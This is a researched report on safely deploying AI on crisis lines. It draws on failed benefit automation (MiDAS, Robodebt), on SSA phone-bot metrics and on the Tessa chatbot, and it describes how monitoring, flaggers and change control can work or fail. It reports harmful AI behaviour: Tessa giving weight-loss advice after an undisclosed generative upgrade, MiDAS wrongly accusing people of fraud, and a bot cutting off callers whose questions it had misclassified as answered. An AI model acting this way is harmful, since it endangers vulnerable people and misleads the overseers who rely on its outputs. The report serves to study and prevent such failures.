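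The layoff notices were one of several causes. Texas had been shrinking this workforce since 1995, when it had 12,487 filled posts, and Austin had plenty of other jobs. The new computer system also slowed staff down. The state had again relied on the rollout going to plan when it decided in 2005 to build several new benefit programmes into that system, expecting it to be statewide before they started. The rollout stopped, but the new programmes went ahead. Clients in the new system were soon scattered across Texas, and offices everywhere needed staff who could use both the old and new systems. The old system was also failing, and was unavailable to staff for more than 2,600 hours in the 2007 financial year.

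A crisis line could make the same mistake if it stops maintaining its old call-routing software once an AI pilot begins, or signs a contract for a new service that only the AI can provide.

Ending the contract was slow too. The state and Accenture tried to shrink it to $541 million, failed to agree on terms, and gave up in March 2007. The commission then made emergency agreements with Maximus, a subcontractor, to keep the call centres running, and bought $28.5 million worth of computers, phones and furniture Accenture had acquired for the job. Texas ultimately paid Accenture $244 million, according to the Texas Tribune (2015).

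### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan went further than Indiana or Texas and let software decide some cases by itself. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency used a $47 million system called MiDAS to detect fraudulent benefit claims. Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later reviewed some of these cases, and 93% of the fraud findings it checked were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

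That figure is the share of reviewed fraud findings that were false, not the error rate for all unemployment claims, most of which never led to an accusation. It is still very high. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a fault in importing data, which meant the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

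The error rate was still intolerable when staff were involved. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) also reviewed cases that the computer had identified and staff had worked on to some degree. It overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5%. That is much lower than 93%, but the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap can't be credited entirely to the staff.

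In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wages across the weeks. Suppose someone earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging turns this into about $462 a week for the whole quarter, so the person seems to have been earning while claiming. A staff member who sees only the average will probably approve the computer's finding. Likewise, a counsellor who reads only an AI's summary of a conversation could approve the AI's risk rating when it is wrong.

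Michigan's benefits agency switched off the automatic decisions in August 2015 and left fraud findings to trained staff. That was easier than undoing the harm they had caused. The state had already seized people's pay and tax refunds, and those who sued spent years in court. In 2019, Michigan's Supreme Court limited the class action to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022).

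A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the settlement covered about 3,000 people, while Government Technology puts the number falsely accused at 20,000 or more. Replacing the software also took years. The agency's director told the state's auditors in a letter that work on a $78 million replacement had begun only the year before (Dale, 2023).

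### Robodebt's improving error rate

Australia made a similar mistake on a national scale. Its scheme, which became known as Robodebt, checked for benefit overpayments. Recipients reported their income every two weeks, but the tax office held annual figures. The software divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported.

If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months unemployed, averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, including the 13 without pay. A person who had reported everything correctly could therefore appear to owe money. Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, often by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the figure themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

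In 2016 the scheme went from following up about 20,000 mismatches a year to roughly 20,000 a week. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, criticised the planning and called for a more incremental rollout. By the Ombudsman's follow-up report in 2019, the share of debts the department later reduced or withdrew had fallen from about 16% to 8%.

The scheme appeared to be improving and would have passed a stage gate that required the department to reduce or withdraw fewer than 10% of debts, even though debts based on averaged income had no proper legal basis. The government conceded this in the Federal Court in November 2019 and stopped relying on averaging alone. In 2021 the court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

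Both things could be true because the 8% measured how often the department changed its own decisions, which it usually did only after someone objected. If a person couldn't find old payslips, or paid to make the letters stop, the debt would have counted as correct. Clearer letters could lower the rate by prompting more people to send payslips before the department settled on an amount. But the law required proof that a person owed money for a particular fortnight, and no improvement of that kind could make an annual average prove that.

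A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts. It also found that government lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began, and that officials had misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation.

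The Ombudsman's advice about the rollout was sensible, but following it could not have made the scheme lawful. Smaller stages would only have reduced the number of unlawful demands. A crisis line therefore has to settle the legal questions before its first stage, and an outside reviewer should ask to read the legal advice itself, because a manager's summary may leave out the unfavorable parts.

### What the cases share and where they differ

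| Case | Reach when the agency stopped | Time from launch to stopping | What took longest to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 59 of 92 counties | 15 months to halt the expansion, 26 to end the contract | Enrolment |
| Texas | Two counties, plus children's health insurance statewide | 4 months to suspend the pilot | Staffing and processing times |
| Michigan | The whole state | Nearly two years | Compensation |
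| Australia | The whole country | About three years from the national rollout | Refunds and legal claims |

Texas had the smallest first stage and stopped soonest, but four cases are too few to prove that the small stage caused the early stop. Texas also had the advantage of people outside the project who were looking for problems and had the standing to report them. Mannix and colleagues report that the Department of Agriculture and an independent contractor monitored the pilot from its first months, after a local research group had warned about the design.

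In all four places, the people harmed by mistakes had to do much of the work of catching them. Indiana's operators often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate. Texas sent families letters asking for information they had already supplied. In Michigan and Australia, people had to show that an accusation or a debt was wrong. Relying on the people harmed to find errors works poorly even when they have lost money and have a letter to complain about, and it would be useless on a crisis line.

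The cases differ most in what stopping the automation could achieve. Michigan and Australia could end the automatic decisions fairly quickly, and then owed people money. Indiana and Texas needed caseworkers, whom repayments could not replace. An AI that replaces counsellors is closer to the Indiana and Texas cases. A copilot or triage tool that gives bad advice is closer to Michigan's system, because the staff are still there, though they may have got used to agreeing with the tool.

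Indiana also had a warning that the others lacked, because Texas had suspended its pilot in May 2006, seven months before Indiana signed with IBM. In August 2006, Pew reported that both states had put their plans on hold, Indiana because of trouble with the bidding. Indiana then went ahead with much the same design, including call centres, a large transfer of staff to the contractor and an assumption that community groups would help applicants without pay. A crisis line considering a supplier's system should find out where else the system has failed and what is different this time.

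These four cases are well known because they went wrong, so they can't show how often automation fails. Researchers could measure the damage afterwards because benefits agencies keep records of who was enrolled, what they earned and what the state took from them. A crisis line would have to start collecting its own records before the AI takes any calls.

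## Monitoring the live service

An AI that passes a stage gate can still get worse later, because its callers, the supplier's software or the number of counsellors on shift may change. A crisis service therefore has to monitor the AI for as long as it talks to callers, and should take the same measurements of its counsellors for comparison.

### What to watch

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
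|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | Reviewed contacts in which the AI encourages harm or gives dangerous advice | The rate also falls when reviewers get tired or careless |
| Missed risk | Callers in danger whom the AI didn't ask about suicide, refer or escalate | Nobody knows how many callers were in danger |
| Failed handoffs | Callers who needed or asked for a person and didn't reach one within the agreed time | A transfer into a full queue can look like a success |
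| Abandonment | Callers who leave before getting help, and the point at which they leave | Someone who gives up on the AI can look like someone it helped |
| Repeat contacts | People who come back within a day or a week | On a crisis line, coming back can be a good sign |
| Outcomes by group | All of the above, by language, age, disability and time of day | Small groups give unreliable rates |

Failed handoffs are easy to overlook because transfers and the conversations that should follow them are often logged separately. Suppose the AI sends 40 callers to the counsellors' queue one evening and 12 hang up before anyone answers. The AI's log will list 40 transfers and the counsellors' log will list 28 conversations. Neither log will contain an error, so someone has to match the two to find the 12 callers who hung up.

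The abandonment rate measures something different when an AI answers. A person who leaves a queue before anyone answers hasn't had any help. If the AI answers at once, there is no queue to abandon, and the rate could fall to almost nothing on the first day. But people who would have given up in the queue may now give up three messages into a conversation, and the log may not distinguish them from people who got what they needed. Counsellors should read a sample of the conversations that end abruptly.

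Repeat contacts are also hard to interpret. A crisis caller may ring again because the first conversation helped, whereas a second call to a benefits office on the same day usually means the first one failed. The service can compare the repeat-contact rate for the AI's callers with the rate for the counsellors' callers in the same weeks, instead of setting a fixed limit. It can link calls through a coded version of the phone number, but this won't work for people who withhold their number.

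An average failure rate can hide a much higher rate in one group of callers. If the AI fails 1% of English speakers and 5% of Spanish speakers, and a tenth of callers speak Spanish, the overall failure rate is 1.4%, which would not trigger an alarm set at 2%.

### Reading transcripts at random

The most reliable way to estimate how often the AI fails is to have trained staff read a random sample of its conversations. Because the sample is random, its failure rate is a fair estimate of the rate in the unread conversations.

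Random review works well for catching common lapses. Suppose the AI on a crisis line has 200 contacts a day and reviewers read 20 of them. If the AI skips a required safety question in 5% of contacts, the reviewers will see about one case a day.

Rare failures take much longer to find. At full traffic of 200 contacts a day, an AI that gives a harmful reply in one contact out of 200 will do so about once a day. If reviewers read a random tenth of the transcripts, they will find the first harmful reply after about ten days on average, or about 50 days if the rate is one in 1,000. Reading every transcript avoids this sampling delay and is practical in a small stage, but at full traffic it would take 50 staff hours a day at 15 minutes per transcript.

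Reviewers who read only the transcript of a phone call also miss slurred speech and long silences, and the transcription software may get an important word wrong if the caller mumbles it. Reviewers should listen to some of the recordings as well.

### How many people a good flagger misses

A flagger is software that scans every conversation and marks the ones a person should look at. Two measures of its accuracy are *sensitivity*, the share of dangerous contacts it flags, and *specificity*, the share of other contacts it does not flag.

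Suppose 2% of 10,000 contacts involve someone at imminent risk, and the flagger is fairly good, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | At imminent risk | Not at imminent risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags (27%) are correct. The flagger misjudges few callers, but false alarms still outnumber correct flags because there are 49 callers who are not at imminent risk for each one who is. Staff may start to skim the flags if nearly three in four are false. Copenhagen's dispatchers had an even higher share of false alarms, and the alerts did not make them faster.

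The review workload depends on the size of the service. A line with 200 contacts a day would get about 13 flags, which would take a reviewer a little over three hours. A network with 10,000 contacts a day would need about 168 staff hours every day.

The 20 people the flagger misses are a bigger worry, and they are very hard to find because they make up only about one in 467 of the 9,330 unflagged contacts. If reviewers read 300 unflagged contacts chosen at random, they would have a 53% chance of finding nobody at imminent risk. The service might then wrongly conclude that the flagger misses no one.

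A service can make the flagger more cautious. If that raised sensitivity to 95% and lowered specificity to 90%, the flagger would miss 10 people instead of 20, but it would raise 1,170 flags instead of 670. Finding each extra person would take 50 extra reviews, or about 12.5 hours of staff time. That seems reasonable on a crisis line, provided the service has enough staff and they still read each flag carefully.

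The flagger shouldn't be a second copy of the chatbot. Suppose each fails to recognise 20 of the 200 people at imminent risk. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about two people will be missed by both. If both systems miss the same indirect hints, they may miss the same 20 people. Before relying on a flagger, a service should test it on conversations where its own chatbot missed the danger.

Speed also matters because a flag raised during the conversation can bring in a counsellor while the caller is still there. If a supervisor doesn't read the flag until the next morning, the service can only follow up, and only if the caller left contact details.

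### Why complaints come too late

Complaints cost little to collect and can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. But callers will report only some of the harmful replies they get. If they report 2%, for example, the first harmful reply reported will be, on average, the 50th to occur (1/0.02 = 50), whatever the size of the deployment stage.

If the AI gives a harmful reply in one contact out of 200, fifty harmful replies will take 50 × 200 = 10,000 contacts.

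| Contacts with the AI per day | Harmful replies | Average time to the first complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | One every 20 days | 1,000 days |
| 50 | One every 4 days | 200 days |
| 200 | One a day | 50 days |

These are averages, so the wait could be much longer. There is a 13% chance that the service will send more than 100 harmful replies before anyone complains.

A first stage with 10 contacts a day would handle 300 in 30 days. The AI would give one or two harmful replies on average, yet there is a 97% chance that the service would receive no complaint about them. If reviewers read all 300 conversations and recognised every harmful reply, they would have a 78% chance of finding at least one. The service therefore can't use an absence of complaints as the criterion for moving past a small stage.

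A service should still take every complaint seriously. If users report 2% of bad replies, one valid complaint suggests dozens of similar replies, so staff should search the transcripts for them straight away. The early complaints about Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot, warranted such a search.

Making it easier to complain helps too. If people reported 10% of harmful replies instead of 2%, the first complaint would come after an average of 10 harmful replies rather than 50. Counsellors who take over from the AI can also pass on what callers tell them about it.

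### The US Social Security phone line

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement and disability benefits to about 75 million Americans. Its national phone line is a useful case because the agency's own watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, checked the figures. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) covers the 2025 fiscal year, from October 2024 to September 2025.

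In April 2025, SSA launched an AI bot that greets callers by asking how it can help, according to AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. The auditors describe a chatbot that answers 74 frequently asked questions. They report that automation of all kinds handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in fiscal 2025, up from about 300,000 a month the year before.

That increase is probably overstated. Until April 2025, the Social Security Administration (SSA) counted automated responses instead of calls, so a person who asked about a replacement card and then about an office location counted twice. A table SSA published in 2026 gives 24.7 million callers served by self-service from October 2024 to April 2025, or 3.5 million a month. The audit's total for the year is 34.7 million, which leaves about 10 million for the next five months, or 2 million a month. Demand fell over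 the same period, so the counting error may explain only part of the drop.

The starting figure is doubtful too. The same table gives 6.7 million self-service callers for the first seven months of fiscal 2024, which is nearly a million a month rather than 300,000. On those figures, automation roughly doubled instead of growing almost tenfold. A crisis line should define what counts as one contact before the AI takes its first call, and keep that definition afterwards.

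### How callbacks shrank the average wait

SSA's main measure of its phone service is the average speed of answer. SSA offers a callback to callers who face a wait of more than five minutes. If they accept the first offer, SSA counts their wait as zero, however long the callback takes.

In fiscal 2025, employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who stayed on hold and spoke to another 23.8 million people through callbacks. The people who held waited 59 minutes on average, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. Counting every callback as zero gives

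(9.3 million × 59 + 23.8 million × 0) / 33.1 million ≈ 16.6 minutes

This is close to the 15.9 minutes that Nextgov gives as SSA's published average. The small gap may come from rounding and the exact way SSA averages its calls. But the auditors found that people who chose a callback waited 108.6 minutes on average. Including those waits gives

(9.3 million × 59 + 23.8 million × 108.6) / 33.1 million ≈ 95 minutes

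Ninety-five minutes overstates the inconvenience, since someone waiting for a callback can do other things, but 16 minutes doesn't describe either group. The average can also improve without anyone getting help sooner. Suppose 100 callers each wait an hour, and callbacks are counted as zero wait. If 50 callers take callbacks, the average speed of answer is 30 minutes, and if 80 do, it is 12.

An AI on a crisis line would distort this measure even more, because it could answer every call within a second. The service should instead measure how long people who need a counsellor wait to speak to one, counting from their first contact. A callback two hours later may not help someone in danger.

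SSA also lacked some data that would have made its average wait easier to judge. It had no figure for the median wait, and it didn't record the estimated wait it gave people who accepted callbacks, so nobody could check whether it called them back on time.

### The callers missing from the figures

The average wait excludes about 25 million calls that ended without the caller getting any service. Some callers got a busy message, which ended about 29% of attempts to reach an employee in March 2025. Others hung up after holding for an average of 22 to 38 minutes, depending on the month.

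SSA also counted a call as abandoned if the caller missed three callback attempts, or if staff hadn't called back by the end of the day. In the second case, SSA cancelled the request instead of carrying it over to the next day, even though the caller hadn't given up. A crisis line should count callbacks it fails to make as its own failures, separately from callers who hang up.

SSA knew even less about what callers thought of the automated system. It offered a survey only to callers who had spoken with an employee, and 87% of those who answered the relevant question said SSA had resolved their issue on the first contact. Callers who used only the automated system could leave feedback on SSA's website, which collects comments about all its services.

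SSA had no direct survey evidence on the 37% of calls that automation handled that year. From May to September 2025, 3.8 million callers hung up on the automated system without giving a response or completing anything. The system served roughly 10 million callers in the same months. Some of those who hung up may have misdialled or changed their minds.

SSA told the auditors that it routinely reviews transcripts of calls with employees and with automation. The auditors tested the phone statistics but didn't assess whether the bot's answers were correct.

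### The agency's case and its critics'

SSA has a reasonable case. The auditors recalculated its published figures, found them accurate by SSA's own definitions, and concluded that service had improved. The Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) stresses that the average speed of answer fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 minutes in September, and that SSA served 65% more callers than the year before. The hold times and callback times that SSA left out of its headline figure also fell sharply.

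The 65% figure includes callers served by automation, so the counting problem affects it too. The bot also can't account for all of the improvement in speed, because SSA moved field-office staff to the phones in July 2025, the month the average fell from 13.3 to 7.5 minutes.

SSA's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told Congress that the agency measures waits as every industry does (Office of Rep. Larson, *Social Security chief touts customer service metrics*, 2026). In the summer of 2025, SSA removed several wait figures from its public website. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* reports that Bisignano called such figures "discouraging" and suggested they might put people off calling. He may be right, but publishing only the lower number leaves people unprepared for an hour on hold.

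The Social Security War Room, a group of Senate Democrats, made over 50 test calls to SSA in June 2025. More than half never reached a human, and the rest waited 102 minutes on average. Nextgov reports that the inspector general's figure for people who held that month was 64.5 minutes, while SSA's average speed of answer was 13.3 minutes. The small test seems to have overstated the typical hold, but holding did take far longer than SSA's published average suggested.

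Former SSA officials also dispute that the bot was ready. They told KFF Health News that the agency had tested it under President Biden and judged that it needed more work. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the chief information officer at the time, said her team wanted to clean up the policy information behind the bot first, so that its answers would be consistent and accurate. SSA didn't respond to KFF's questions.

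Early users ran into the kind of trouble Escobar-Alava described. John McGing, a former SSA employee, called on his son's behalf with an unusual question about overpayments. The bot kept giving him generic answers, and pressing keys did nothing. He eventually reached a person after what he took to be a glitch. AARP made about 25 test calls and found that the bot sometimes failed to answer basic questions about survivor benefits, or confused two benefits. A legal aid lawyer told AARP that the bot had improved dramatically since its launch, but still cut some people off after classifying their question as answered. A log that records only whether an employee took the call could count these callers as served.

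The burden may not fall evenly. Savin, Freitag and Borus interviewed 52 benefits specialists for *In the last year, it’s gotten a lot worse*. The specialists said that people with psychiatric, cognitive or communication disabilities had the most difficulty with SSA's new systems. Several specialists had learned which word to repeat until the bot put them through to a person, but callers without such help may never discover it. One attorney said of calls that SSA sent to the wrong office, "even though you're getting answered, you're not getting helped." These interviews can't show how common the problems were, but they suggest which groups SSA should count separately.

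Waiting times also don't measure how the line treats people in danger. In January 2026, SSA taught staff newly assigned to the phones to remind suicidal callers that suicide was "only one option", according to Government Executive's *‘Suicide is only one option’* (2026). An expert on crisis lines told the outlet that staff should instead arrange a "warm handoff", in which they stay with the caller until a crisis line picks up. Bisignano later said that SSA had changed the training materials. The mistake became known because employees objected, so a monitoring plan should give frontline staff a quick way to report what they see.

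### What changed in 2026

SSA's published figures improved again in 2026. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), a summary of the agency's announcement, gives an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes for the fiscal year, compared with 28 minutes in fiscal 2024. Automation handled 40% of calls.

The Social Security Administration (2026) reported an average wait of 0.6 minutes in July, down 98% from 34 minutes in fiscal 2024. But SSA's table gives 34 minutes as the average for October to April of that year, when waits were longer than in the year as a whole. Comparing one month with a longer, busier period makes the improvement look bigger.

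An average of 0.6 minutes is also hard to interpret because callbacks count as zero waits. The average would be the same if everyone waited 36 seconds or if 97 callers in 100 took a callback and the other three held for 20 minutes. The August announcement doesn't give the average wait for a callback, so readers can't tell which is closer to the truth. Kathleen Romig, a former SSA official, said in Advisor Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* that she hoped conditions had improved but found the claims hard to believe.

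The number of people SSA's employees spoke to is better evidence of improvement. They served 22.9 million callers on the national line from October 2025 to April 2026, up 31% from the same months a year earlier, according to SSA's table. A change in how callbacks count toward the average wait can't explain that increase. Self-service fell from 24.7 million callers to 13.2 million, partly because SSA had corrected its counting. So the gain came from employees answering more calls, and the bot's contribution remains unclear. About 12.2 million of the 48.3 million calls, or a quarter, still appear to have ended without service.

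Martin O'Malley said that when he ran the Social Security Administration under Biden, the agency gave priority to resolving a caller's problem on the first call. A crisis line could similarly check whether each person who needed a counsellor reached one the first time they tried.

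## Software changes after launch and the failure of the Tessa chatbot

A crisis service needs a say over changes to its AI, as well as monitoring that can reveal them. In May 2023 Tessa, a chatbot on the website of the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), gave visitors dieting advice. Its designers had believed this was impossible because they had written all its replies in advance, but the company that ran the chatbot had altered it the year before.

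### A course with prewritten replies

The Tessa chatbot began as a cheap substitute for human moderators. US researchers had an online course to prevent eating disorders in young women. It worked better when a person guided the users, but moderators cost too much for the course to reach large numbers. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers, with funding from NEDA, turned the course into an introduction and eight text conversations led by a chatbot. The chatbot ran on the platform of a private company, X2AI, which later became Cass.

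Tessa was *rule-based*, meaning that it followed a script and sent only replies that people had written. AI played a small part by classifying a user's message as positive, negative or unsure to help Tessa select a reply, though Tessa could still select the wrong one.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomised trial that compared the chatbot with a waiting list in 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen 0.19 standard deviations more in the chatbot group than in the waiting-list group, which is a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user did better than about 58% of the women on the waiting list, compared with 50% if the chatbot had done nothing.

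The chatbot made no significant difference to the women's depression, anxiety or acceptance of thinness as an ideal. But it seemed to prevent some eating disorders, as the odds of still being free of one at six months were 2.13 times as high in the chatbot group (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59).

The trial can't show whether Tessa was better than a leaflet or a human moderator, because the comparison group got nothing. In November 2025, outside advisers told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that waiting lists may not be ideal controls for studies of AI therapy, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025).

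### What the researchers found in the transcripts

Before the trial results came out, Chan and colleagues had collected 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, and seven team members read the transcripts every month. When Tessa asked one user for a small healthy eating goal, the user answered "Don't eat", and Tessa suggested a pat on the back for the hard work. The team replaced the praise with thanks for thinking about the question, which still did not address the user's answer.

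X2AI's platform also caused problems because it had a crisis module that reacted to certain phrases in any conversation. When a user wrote that negative talk about bodies was only "hurting myself", the module asked about suicide, and the conversation repeated itself until the user gave up. The team turned off some of the platform's other functions but kept this one in case a user was in a real crisis.

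Fixes and additions also caused new faults. In January 2020 the team added a reminder for people who hadn't entered their study number, and after that some users couldn't stop Tessa from messaging them.

The earlier reviews helped, and from 10 March 2020 the team found only a few minor errors in another 26,305 lines of user comments. Reading all the transcripts took at most 60 hours over six months. Chan and colleagues advised developers to keep reading transcripts even after they consider a program finished, because a later change could introduce new problems.

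### The upgrade and the first complaints

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Sometime that year, Cass made what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade". It included a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could now give replies that nobody had written in advance. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives the fullest account of what followed.

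In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder charity, sent NEDA screenshots of Tessa's advice to choose fruit over an "unhealthy" snack such as chips. NEDA passed them on to Cass, and the wording quickly disappeared. Rauws says that early in 2023 NEDA reported another answer that broke its guidelines. This one came from the generative feature, and Cass again dealt with it right away. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said she didn't know which incident he meant.

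### From the closure notice to Tessa's removal

NEDA also had a helpline, which nearly 70,000 people used in its last full year. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that five or six paid staff, two supervisors and 90 to 165 volunteers ran it. Contacts had more than doubled since before the pandemic. The helpline couldn't respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and answering a message could take 6 to 11 days. NEDA described it as an information line, but many people who contacted it were suicidal or suffering abuse.

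The staff's vote to form a union became official on 27 March 2023. Four days later, NEDA told them on a call that the helpline would close and they would lose their jobs. The board's chair described "a transition to Tessa", expected around 1 June. NEDA also invited the volunteers to test the chatbot, according to Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization*.

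People who tried Tessa that spring soon found faults. One volunteer got links unrelated to her questions. Tessa was designed to improve body image, but when a Vice reporter wrote "I hate my body" to it, she got no reply.

Then Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon told her to lose 1 to 2 pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, got similar advice. Maxwell said NEDA officials first called her claims a lie on social media, then deleted the post after she sent screenshots, according to Fortune (2023). On 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots, NEDA took Tessa down, but it still closed the helpline.

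Thompson told VentureBeat that "bad actors" had been trying to trick Tessa, and that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages had gone wrong. Some people may well have been trying to trick it, since traffic had risen by 600% after news reports about the helpline. But Maxwell's first question was one that any visitor to NEDA's website might ask.

The 0.1% is also hard to interpret because it counts messages instead of people. The figure comes from Cass, which found about 25 unhealthy messages over the holiday weekend, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). That implies roughly 25,000 messages in total. If a typical conversation had 25 messages, there would have been about 1,000 conversations, and up to 2.5% of them could have included an unhealthy message.

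NEDA told the newspaper that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaining to the organisation, but Ostroff's complaint had reached NEDA seven months earlier.

### What the parties dispute

Rauws says NEDA's contract covered the upgrade, but Thompson says Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, she says the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Both could be right about the facts, since a contract can allow upgrades in general and the vendor can still make one without telling the client.

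NEDA's behaviour fits its account. Days before the scandal, it assured Vice that Tessa was rule-based and followed "predetermined pathways", which would have been reckless if it knew otherwise. Cass was slow to explain. Thompson quoted Rauws as still trying to work out how a "closed system" had produced the advice, and Rauws didn't at first tell The Wall Street Journal whether Tessa had generative features. The Daily Beast's *Eating Disorder Group Unaware of Chatbot’s AI Upgrade Before It Went Rogue* reports that he later told the newspaper Cass had added AI to its chatbots, including Tessa, in 2022.

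It is unclear who wrote the October text. Rauws says the advice about snacks was part of Tessa's script and had nothing to do with generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, says her team didn't write it. Someone else may have added it to the script later. A dated record of every edit would have settled the question.

NEDA told Vice that Tessa was not a replacement for the helpline, and later said that people had confused two separate decisions. But its leaders had linked the two, first in the chair's remark on the call and also when Thompson told volunteers by email that NEDA would "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology, naming Tessa. NEDA was right that Tessa couldn't do the helpline's work, which was a good reason not to describe the change as a transition.

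Abbie Harper, one of the dismissed workers, calls the helpline's closure plain union busting in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot*, and the union filed charges of unfair labour practices. NEDA denies that the closure was connected to the union. It says its board had been reviewing the helpline for three years, and it cites long waits, rising insurance premiums, and new duties to report abuse and suicide risk.

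The timing looks bad for NEDA, but it doesn't prove its motive. The helpline had real problems, and the workers had complained about some of them. They had asked for adequate staffing and more training in the summer of 2022, before they sought union recognition.

### Four failures that needed different remedies

NEDA relied on evidence about a different program used for a different purpose. Sharp, Torous and West (2023) point out in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* that results from a rule-based chatbot may not apply to a generative one, or even to the same chatbot after an upgrade. They also doubt that Tessa was ever truly rule-based, given its inappropriate replies. That inference is weak, because a fixed script can easily produce a bad reply to an unexpected message. Chan and colleagues call Tessa a hybrid, but the AI they describe didn't write Tessa's replies.

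The change of purpose would have mattered even without the upgrade. Chan and colleagues screened some of their participants, excluded those who appeared to already have an eating disorder, and told them how to reach NEDA's helpline. Closing the helpline removed that safeguard and left Tessa as an obvious place for the helpline's callers to turn.

The second failure was that the people responsible for Tessa didn't know it had changed. Fitzsimmons-Craft was no longer involved in its development, and in May 2023 she was still telling reporters that it couldn't go off the rails. If every reply is supposed to come from a script, a simple program can compare each one with the script and flag any sentence that isn't there. Such a check could have warned Fitzsimmons-Craft, because it would have caught Tessa's first generative answer, whether or not that answer was harmful.

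The third failure was that NEDA and Cass dealt with the complaints one at a time. Deleting a sentence of bad advice about snacks solves the problem in a scripted chatbot, but generative AI can give the same advice in different words a minute later. In October, NEDA could have asked Cass who had written the text and when, and compared the live version with the researchers' script. At the pace Chan and colleagues managed, one person could have read the transcripts of the 25,000 messages from the holiday weekend in about 10 to 13 hours.

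NEDA sensibly switched off the chatbot within a day, but it had no human service to return to. It had already told its trained staff to leave and asked its volunteers to give up one-to-one support. People who had relied on the helpline lost both the human service and the chatbot.

### Change control for a crisis line

Change control would have addressed the second and third failures most directly. The service and its supplier first record exactly which model, instructions, filters and scripts have passed the tests, and give that fixed combination a version number. Every transcript includes the number, so staff can tell which version produced a bad reply and who else used that version.

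The amount of notice and testing should depend on what the change could do to callers. The periods below are suggestions.

| Change | Example | Notice and approval | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency restriction | Removing a harmful reply or switching off a feature | The supplier acts at once and tells the service the same day | Scripted cases within a day |
| Correction of a fact | A clinic's new phone number | A second person checks it | The affected cases |
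| New behaviour | Different instructions, filters or risk thresholds | 30 days' notice; the clinical lead approves | The whole acceptance sheet, then an early stage |
| New model, ability or group of callers | Generative answers in a scripted chatbot | 90 days' notice; the service agrees in writing | Everything again, including shadow mode |

All this can delay safety improvements. An emergency route avoids much of that delay, provided that it only lets a supplier restrict what the AI does. Cass was right to remove the October text immediately, but adding a feature that answers any question could have waited.

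Even a small change can break something, as the January 2020 reminder did, so after every change the service should rerun a set of standard cases, including some written for its own callers. Advice to lose a pound or two a week is reasonable for many people but can be dangerous for someone with anorexia, so a supplier that tests a feature for the general public could miss the problem.

The contract has to make these rules enforceable. It should define a change as anything that can alter a reply, even if the supplier calls it maintenance. It should also let the service read the change log, refuse an update without penalty, and keep using the old version for an agreed period. NEDA got Tessa for free, which may have left it with little bargaining power. A small charity in that position can at least ask for a written promise that the supplier won't add generative features without its consent.

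A right to refuse an update is useful only if someone at the service can judge it. If a crisis line requires 3,000 clean shadow-mode contacts before it accepts a new model, reading the transcripts at 15 minutes each takes 750 hours, or nearly 19 weeks for one full-time reviewer. If the supplier releases a new model every three months, the service needs more than one full-time reviewer.

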